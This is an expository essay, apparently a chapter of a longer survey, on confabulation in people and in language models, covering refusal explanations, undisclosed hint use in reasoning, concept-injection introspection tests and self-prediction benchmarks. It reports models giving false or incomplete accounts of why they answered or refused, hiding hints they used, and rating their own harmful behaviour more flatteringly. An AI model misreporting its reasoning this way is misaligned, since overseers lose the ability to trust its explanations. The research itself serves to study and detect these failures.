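Gemma refused because the researchers had changed its activations, but the reason it gave was an unrelated warning about the dangers of yoga. Psychologists have long studied similar behavior in people. They call it confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false or ungrounded account without being aware of having made it up. Much of the case for distrusting a model's stated reasons draws on this research.

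### Patients with memory loss and divided brains

The word "confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. Korsakoff syndrome, for example, leaves large gaps in memory, which some patients fill with invented events. A man who has spent the week in hospital might say he returned from a business trip yesterday. According to *The Character of Confabulation*, Kopelman's 1987 study of Korsakoff and Alzheimer patients distinguished spontaneous confabulations, which are confident, elaborate and coherent, from provoked ones, which are shorter wrong answers to direct questions. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that confabulating patients aren't lying, because they believe what they say.

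It is hard to prove that a memory patient had no access to the truth, because nobody can list what a damaged memory still holds. Experiments on split-brain patients solve this problem. Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, and each half controls the opposite hand and receives input from the opposite side of the visual field. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one half.

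*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When he had to pick matching cards, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. Asked why, he said "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. His left hemisphere, which was speaking, had not seen the snow. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that he could have replied "I don't know".

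In a similar test, a patient's right hemisphere read the command "stand up". He stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said he needed to stretch. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* calls this pure confabulation, because his left hemisphere had no information about the command.

Gazzaniga named the system that produces these stories the interpreter. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports his claim that everyone has one, and that the surgery only makes it visible. This is a large generalization from a few patients with severe epilepsy. In an intact brain, information crosses between the halves, so the interpreter would often have access to the real cause.

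Refusals partly reverse the split-brain case. The patient gave a reason without knowing the real one, whereas a model with suppressed knowledge falsely replies "I don't know."

### Stockings and faces

The classic evidence about healthy people comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. A test with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a bias to the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

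In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting a memory of how they chose. In their view, an outsider could make that judgment equally well. In one test of this idea, women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had only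 a summary of the details guessed how much each one would influence the ratings.

The women's reports correlated with the observers' guesses at between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, both groups were right, and their answers correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's reports correlated with the true effects at −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. People can therefore give an accurate reason without inside information if the real cause is also the obvious one.

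Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that position may have been only one cause of the choice, so shoppers could have been right that something else mattered more. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have since objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application experiment found evidence that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair seemed finest without knowing why. A model might likewise be able to report a state but not its cause.

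Averages over a group can't show that any particular shopper was wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to show that an individual's explanation is wrong. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% by any measure.

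Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, confidence and emotion as choices they had. Some of their reasons cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so those reasons must have been confabulated. Other reasons described the face they had originally picked. For example, one participant praised a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. This shows that a trace of the real choice had survived, even though the participant hadn't noticed the swap.

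The effect, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness, also appears among the people whose judgments help train language models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses, then swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. But people may notice more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found evidence of covert detection in participants' pupil size.

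### Telling confabulation from other false accounts

A false stated reason need not be a confabulation. The alternatives predict different things, so experiments can in principle separate them.

| Kind of account | How it arises | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model composes a plausible reason without using the real cause | Changing the real cause leaves the reason alone; changing what looks plausible alters it |
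| Lie | The model has the real cause available and gives another reason in order to mislead | Researchers can recover the real cause from the model, and the reason shifts with what there is to gain |
| Hallucination | The model produces a false statement about the world | Checking the statement against the world is enough |
| Honest error | The model relies on real evidence that happens to mislead | Correcting the evidence corrects the reason |
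| Trained script | The model repeats wording from its training | The same wording follows unrelated causes, and differs between developers |

The line between confabulation and hallucination depends on how the terms are used. *The Character of Confabulation* applies the clinical term to wrong answers in a trivia quiz, which most researchers would call hallucinations. The paper also reports that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 69% of questions with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it refused none and gave fabricated answers to 66%, while its accuracy rose from 3% to 17%. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the high refusal rate was a poor measure of how much it knew.

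Scripts are probably common in refusals. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' replies and asked the models whether they had intended it. When the models denied it, Llama models mostly cited policy, Qwen models a lack of intent, and Gemma models a failure of their safety protocols. The real cause in every case was that the researchers had written the text. Similarly, on the harmful requests that Li and colleagues sent to 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6 justified 92% of its refusals on ethical grounds, while 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason. A model can even give a stock answer in place of a real guess. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a large Qwen model's activations and asked it to name the concept. Under some settings, more than 85% of its wrong guesses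 were "apple".

A fluent admission of error doesn't prove that a model has found the error's cause. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match pieces of writing to their authors' ages, then learned the correct answers and had to explain their reasoning. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up, and one model brought up stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. The paper concludes that such explanations are plausible writing that doesn't reveal how the model reached its judgment. A stronger test, which the researchers did not run, would give the model a new example right after its explanation to see whether it did better.

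### Whether a model can be sincere

Confabulation differs from lying in that the speaker believes what they say. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything about its own reasons, so *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* describes only a "structural analog" of confabulation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise draws on the human studies but warns against attributing human thinking to models.

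Sincerity is testable in a narrower sense, where an account is insincere if the model has a different, true account that it could have given and that affects what it does. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how to check for such an account. Researchers listed ten numbered options and told a model to choose one secretly. When they later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten. Every run had the same transcript up to that question, and therefore the same internal state, so the model had made no secret choice that it could lie about. When the researchers established a choice in the text and labeled it secret, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

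Under the narrow meaning, a model that names a "secret choice" it never made is confabulating, and a model that names the wrong option after a choice was established could be lying. The test does not measure experience. A model may also hold the true account somewhere in its activations without being able to put it into words. The test does not cover this case, which is closer to that of a split-brain patient than to lying.

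The contrast with people may also be less sharp than it seems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people learn their own beliefs and intentions by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. If he is right, a person's sincere report of their own beliefs or intentions is also an interpretation, though it draws on far more evidence than a stranger has.

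### The same pattern in language models

The clearest small example of confabulation in a model involves arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens.

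They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do them by whatever means made its predictions more accurate. This is a single case, and people also tend to answer "how did you get that?" with the textbook method. The model's explanation was also partly right, since one pathway does use the 6 and the 9, but like the shoppers' reasons, it was what an outsider would have guessed.

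Experiments with planted hints test the same thing on a larger scale. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

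Young's experiment extended this to 12 open models and 498 questions. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low early figures aren't a general property of reasoning models. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Such a count includes cases where a model mentions a hint without admitting its influence, and different scoring methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, the large gap suggests that many final answers left out a cause that the reasoning contained. This is omission, not confabulation, but a user who sees only the final answer can't tell which has occurred.

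Newer models still have this problem. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. Most models rarely made undisclosed use of complex hints, which a model has to work through before it can use them. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes similar earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Declining a question usually requires no long calculation, so the results for simple hints are probably the better guide to refusals.

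In the experiment closest to a refusal, researchers asked models why they had left something out. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein normally appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a reason to avoid Einstein into the model's private reasoning, which the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups use Einstein's name. Einstein usually disappeared from the list, and the researchers asked the model why.

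Qwen3-8B disclosed the extreme reason in 1% of replies and the mild one in 14%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed them in 5% and 35%, and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 18% and 71%. The models instead gave other reasons, such as wanting to represent a diversity of fields. The rates may be somewhat too low, because the paper counts a follow-up for all 30,000 altered samples, including some in which the model kept Einstein despite the insertion.

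Hao and colleagues also found that directions associated with deception and sycophancy were strongly active while the models made up their explanations. This is some evidence that the explanations were not sincere. At least one model described the contents of its "private" section when it did disclose, so it had access to the real cause in that case. The difference between mild and extreme reasons also fits concealment better than lack of access, which should affect both alike. However, a direction associated with deception may respond to any false or disreputable content, and training a model to sound reasonable could produce the same difference without any aim to mislead.

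### The argument and the objections to it

These findings support an argument about refusals with four premises:

1. One process produces the refusal.
2. Another process produces the explanation.
3. The second process has no reliable access to the first.
4. Training rewards acceptable reasons over accurate ones.

If these are true, the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the refusal, and weaker still of what the model knows.

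Reasoning models are the main difficulty for the first premise, because the text they write before replying can affect whether they refuse. An explanation that repeats a reason from that text could therefore be accurate. But that reason may not be what affected the refusal, and the final reply may leave out the part of the text that did. The argument needs only a weaker version of the premise, that the reply may not mention what determined the refusal.

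A critic of the second premise could point out that a language model has no separate interpreter. The same layers produce the refusal and the explanation, and Son and colleagues found a signal for the type of refusal before the first word of the reply. But two separate skills can share a network. Kim and Kim trained some models only on refusal statements and others only on rationales, which shows that a developer can teach either skill without the other. Claude also seems to have learned to add through one kind of learning and to describe addition through another. "Process" in the premise has to mean a learned skill like these.

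The analogy with split-brain patients is weakest for the third premise, which matters most. Surgery had cut the speaking half of the patient's brain off from the cause. A model's computation for each new word can draw on the activations from earlier words, so the model may have access to information about the cause when it writes the explanation. But it may not use that information, as with the addition. Some apparent self-knowledge also comes only from rereading earlier text. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred a response they had in fact rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time while their earlier reasoning was in view. With only the choice in view, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Direct tests of whether models can report their internal states give mixed results, so "no reliable access"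 is a fair summary for now, but "no access" would be too strong.

The fourth premise is too strong as stated, because an acceptable reason is often the accurate one. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals of harmful requests gave ethical grounds, and for a request to help with a crime those grounds may well match the cause. But the argument still works if training often neither rewards nor penalizes accuracy, and a grader who reads only the reply can't reward accuracy about the cause. This fits a finding by Chen and colleagues, reported by Young, that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

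Even if all four premises hold, many explanations will be correct. Nisbett and Wilson found that people report their reasons accurately when the real cause is plausible, and most refusals probably have plausible causes. But observers with no access to those people's thoughts identified the reasons just as accurately. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model cites safety, the user could have guessed that reason from the request. The explanation is weak evidence in that it adds little to what the request already suggests.

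The conclusion about knowledge is weaker because it requires a further step. Even if a model accurately reports that it declined to name the Danish mayor because the question concerned a private person, the name may or may not be in its weights.

### How far "I don't know" should move a reader

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much such a statement is worth. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" when asked for the mayor's name, and the only possibilities are ignorance and suppression. Bayes' rule says:

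odds of ignorance after the reply = odds before × P(reply | ignorant) / P(reply | suppressed)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose an ignorant model gives this reply 90% of the time and otherwise guesses, while a suppressed model gives it 60% of the time and otherwise cites a policy or reveals the name by mistake. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. A reader who began with even odds should now put the odds that the model is ignorant at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. A reader who was already 80% sure of ignorance, perhaps because the town is tiny, would move only to 86%.

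Under the same assumptions, any other reply would be more informative. An ignorant model gives some other reply 10% of the time, and a suppressed model does so 40% of the time. This likelihood ratio of 0.25 lowers the probability of ignorance from 50% to 20%.

The value of "I don't know" depends on both rates, as other invented figures show.

| Replies "I don't know" if ignorant | Replies "I don't know" if suppressed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ignorance, starting from 50% |
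|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 91% |
| 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

In the last row, the reply is evidence that the model knows the name. This could happen if the model often guesses when it doesn't know an answer, but was trained to withhold information by using a fixed phrase that claims ignorance, as in some unlearning methods. In the third row, the model's "I don't know" deserves some trust. A developer could aim for this by teaching the model different wording for topics it must withhold, then measuring how often it uses each phrase on questions where the developer has established what the model knows.

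The same arithmetic applies to hints. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of using a hint and never mentions one it didn't use. If it acknowledges 25% of the hints it uses, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, its silence lowers the probability that it used one only to 43%. At the 89.9% that Young measured for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, silence would lower it to 9%. At either rate, an acknowledgment would show that the model used the hint. A reason that a model has no training incentive to give, such as "I was told not to discuss this", may likewise be stronger evidence than its silence about such an instruction.

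Asking again adds little evidence if training has attached the phrase "I don't know" to the topic. A model that gives that reply once will then almost certainly give it again, whether it is suppressed or ignorant. The ratio for each later reply is therefore close to 1, and the probability of ignorance stays near 60%, where it stood after the first reply, however many times the user asks. If five such replies were independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, their ratios would multiply to about 7.6 and raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

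## Whether models can observe the causes of their own answers

Asking a model a second time would be more informative if the model could observe what happened inside it when it first answered. The argument that refusal explanations are confabulated depends on the assumption that models have no reliable way to do this. Researchers have tested that assumption directly, but mostly on answers unrelated to refusals. Their results conflict, partly because they use "introspection" to mean different things.

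### The thermometer objection

In the broad sense, a model introspects when it reports on its own internal states and the report depends causally on those states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition of this kind that also requires the report to be accurate, and apply it to two reports from Google's Gemini models.

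Comșa and Shanahan discuss a case in which Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read anything aloud, and they reject its report as an imitation of the way human writers talk about their work.

The other report concerned sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks each token. The lower the temperature, the more often it picks the most probable token. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually replied that it didn't have one. When the prompt stated that it did, and the setting was low, Gemini estimated "relatively low" because its responses had been consistent and accurate. Comșa and Shanahan accept this kind of report as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate.

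Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a comparison. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now report a fever correctly, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. By contrast, you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behavior, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out.

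Song and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks. In their definition, the model's way of learning about its internal states must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They then tested the temperature reports on four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models judged by the style of the sentence, nearly always answering "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was.

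### Comparing a model with other models

The stricter definition leads to a control that any claim of privileged access has to pass. Let A(N → M) be the accuracy of model N's answers to questions about model M, when both models see the same text. M's self-reports show privileged access only if

A(M → M) > A(N → M)

for other models N. A capable model may beat a weaker one at any guessing task, so a careful experiment also has M answer questions about N.

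Models judged their own sampling temperature no better than they judged one another's, but none did better than chance. Temperature is also an odd thing to ask about, because the program applies it after the last layer has finished. The activations therefore contain no record of it except through the tokens it helped to pick, and a model that could read all its own activations would still fail this test.

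Grammar is a fairer test because the relevant state is the model's own output probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study, in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The models' answers matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

The outside predictor can be much simpler than another language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. A small classifier that saw only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues computed the labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the text's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell nearly to that of always giving the most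 common label.

In some experiments, a model has predicted its own behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Binder and colleagues found this in 2024 after fine-tuning the first model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations.

Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but they note that the model may have simulated itself by working through the hypothetical question and using the result. Similarly, a person can find out whether they would laugh at a joke by reading it. They will then predict their own reaction better than a stranger would, without learning why the joke is funny.

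### Predicting one's own output without training

Fine-tuning might have created the ability that Binder and colleagues found. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, therefore tested models without any such training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its own reply, from the first to the tenth.
- It predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
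- It sees one of its replies and picks out the question that produced it from five similar wordings.
- It writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

The researchers barred written reasoning so that a model could not predict its reply by writing it out first. Overall, a model did better on questions about itself than other models did on questions about it (p = 0.021, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifty).

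This is good evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But not all of the tasks require the model to observe an internal state. A copy of a model may guess the secret word from the model's clues because both have the same word associations.

The ethical dilemmas come closer to a test of foresight. Naphade and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning, its immediate choices, and its predictions of what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. But asking a model to predict a considered choice may simply lead it to consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found some support for this in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention over more of the text when asked to predict. They conjecture that this produced a broader analysis of the dilemma.

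### Planting a state and asking about it

A self-report is hard to check when nobody knows the true internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection. It has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request with other words. The remainder is a direction for bread.
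2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the bread direction to the activations at one layer while asking whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Repeat the question without adding anything.

Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words and counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

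Injections didn't raise the rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which makes it less likely that they simply cause the model to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey also invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. This makes it less likely that the model claims an injection just to have a reason to talk about the injected concept, such as bread.

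Most trials failed, sometimes strangely. After an injection of the concept "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The low success rate also makes a denial weak evidence. If a model notices one injection in five and never raises a false alarm, its "yes" would be strong evidence of an injection, but its "no" lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%.

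Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to explaining an answer. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called the word an accident. In other trials, Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, and Claude then accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so Claude's account must have depended on its earlier activations. This is some of the best evidence against the view that models explain themselves only by rereading what they wrote. But the second account was false, since Lindsey had written the word, which shows that a report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about where an answer came from.

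### What the models detect

Critics of concept injection question what the models are detecting. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often classed these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test the Claude version that Lindsey used, but the open models' reports seem to reflect a general sense that something is unusual.

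Singh and colleagues also argue that detection alone would not prove self-monitoring. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be very accurate without representing anything about the model's own states. Lindsey likewise requires that the model represent the state internally, beyond having an impulse to say the injected word, and acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate such a representation.

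Models also notice injected concepts more often than they can identify them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the large Qwen model reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. It reported none in 30 trials without an injection. Under one injection setting, it also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the effect.

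*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation for why a model can notice an injected concept but fail to name it. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, noticing and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. The model learns to notice injections in post-training, but it also learns to refuse at that stage, which makes it deny injections that it would otherwise report.

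*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some reason to think that results from injecting thoughts into a model are relevant to normal self-reports, even though nobody injects thoughts into a chatbot in ordinary use. In the paper's experiment, the components that detect anomalies also helped a model report signals that had arisen in its own processing.

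The intervention behind Gemma's warning about yoga was much like Lindsey's, but the researchers didn't ask Gemma whether it noticed anything. If Gemma had worked like the models in these experiments, it might have noticed that something was unusual without being able to identify a push toward refusing.

### Models as strangers to themselves

The positive results concern a single reply or a state present at that moment. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their own habits. They ran nine evaluations, covering topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, and breaking rules while working as an agent, on models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

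Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

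| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions (averaged) | +0.35 |
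| Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | +0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was thus no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. The last two rows have an advantage, because averaging over several models cancels out some of the noise in each. But a comparison without averaged answers supports the same conclusion. Each model's predictions about itself correlated with its own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25.

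A test like this can find self-knowledge only where models differ. On the evaluation of general ability, the models struggled with the same subjects, so there was almost nothing specific to each model for it to know. The models differed most on the two tests of rule-breaking by agents, where questions about the self scored higher than generic ones (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves scored +0.24 and +0.21 on the same tests, so self-knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap.

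The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When the models worked from a description, their estimates of their own rates of harmful behavior were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

These findings are compatible with Introspect-Bench. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's computation on a prompt contains information about its reply to that prompt, but that no single computation represents its habits across thousands of prompts. If so, a model might have some inside information about whether it will decline the question about the Danish mayor. But "I don't answer questions about private individuals" describes a habit, which the model would have to infer much as an outsider does.

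### Questions about what would have changed the answer

A stated reason for a refusal also implies what the model would have done if that reason had not applied. If a model declines because a question concerns a private person, it should answer a similar question about a public official. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests predictions of this sort with a benchmark of nine question types, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer.

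In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a simple math problem. When researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. The researchers then gave each model both prompts and asked whether the added statement would change its answer, and both models answered that it would not.

A model whose answers rarely change could score well by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that ignores the individual case:

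skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

If edits to a prompt change a model's answer in 5% of cases, a model that always predicts no change scores 0.95 but has a skill of zero. Current models have some skill by this measure, but far less than the maximum. Several of the strongest models made worse predictions than smaller ones.

The benchmark doesn't test for privileged access, since a model may correctly predict its own answers from general knowledge of language models. But when a model can't predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, its account of which part of the prompt led to that answer deserves little trust.

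### Training a model to explain itself

Developers could try to train models to explain themselves accurately. Reinforcement learning on Zeng and colleagues' questions improved the overall skill of three families of open models, but the researchers found no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behavior also changed that behavior, so the model partly learned to describe what it used to do.

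Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way around this in a narrow setting. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed, such as a hint. The correct explanations came from the original model's behavior with and without the hint. The training minimized

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original model's answers

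where λ sets how strongly the training penalizes changes in behavior. Some drift happened anyway, and the explanations followed it. In cases where the old and the new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behavior 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, even though all its training examples described the old behavior. With λ set to zero, the explanations fitted the old behavior better.

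The result also held under a stricter version of the other-model control. Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original Qwen on the first trained model's explanations and behavior. This copy explained the first model's behavior correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the first model itself. Changes to the activations that altered the first model's answers also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the explanations drew on the same internal states as the answers.

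Refusal was one of the study's three main tasks. The prompt included a description of the user, for example as a sex-education teacher or as an assistant in a homework program for children. The task was to state whether removing this description would change a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The effect was weaker here. When the old and new behavior differed, the explanations fit the new behavior in 63% of cases.

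The main difficulty was that safety training had made Qwen's refusals very stable, so the description of the user seldom mattered. Removing the description almost never turned an answer into a refusal, and the trained model never learned to predict the cases where it did. Harmful requests make this problem worse. A model that refuses nearly all of them, however the user is described, can give the correct explanation by always replying that a different description would change nothing. Training then rewards a fixed reply, which the model can give without using its internal states. A developer who wanted honest explanations of refusals would have to train on borderline requests, where small changes to the prompt do affect whether the model refuses.

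Models can also learn to give accurate reports without training on any examples of explanations. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 characters. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as a washing machine's price and noise. The training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how much each attribute mattered to a character.

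Early in training, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences were random, so the model couldn't have improved its reports by relying on common sense. It had learned to act on the preferences long before it could report them accurately, and the smaller Qwen models never learned to do so under the same training.

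Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model could report its preferences accurately when it stored them in earlier layers, where its existing mechanisms for putting information into words could use them. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its early layers.

### Access to a state and access to a cause

When a model explains a refusal, each layer can use what earlier layers computed for the previous tokens, so information that first appears near the end of the network is available only to the few layers that remain. Son and colleagues found a signal that separates refusals due to a gap in knowledge from refusals due to a rule, but it becomes prominent only in those final layers, so the model may have trouble reporting it. Nobody has tested this, and earlier layers already contain subtler differences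 between the two kinds of refusal.

Some causes of a refusal aren't in the model's activations. An imbalance in the ranked data made a chatbot trained with Mu and colleagues' faulty reward model refuse harmless requests. Even with perfect access to its own activations, the chatbot could fail to find any record of that imbalance. Any report of suppression has the same problem because it is a claim about training. A model can observe at most its present state, so it would have to infer its past training or learn about it from text.

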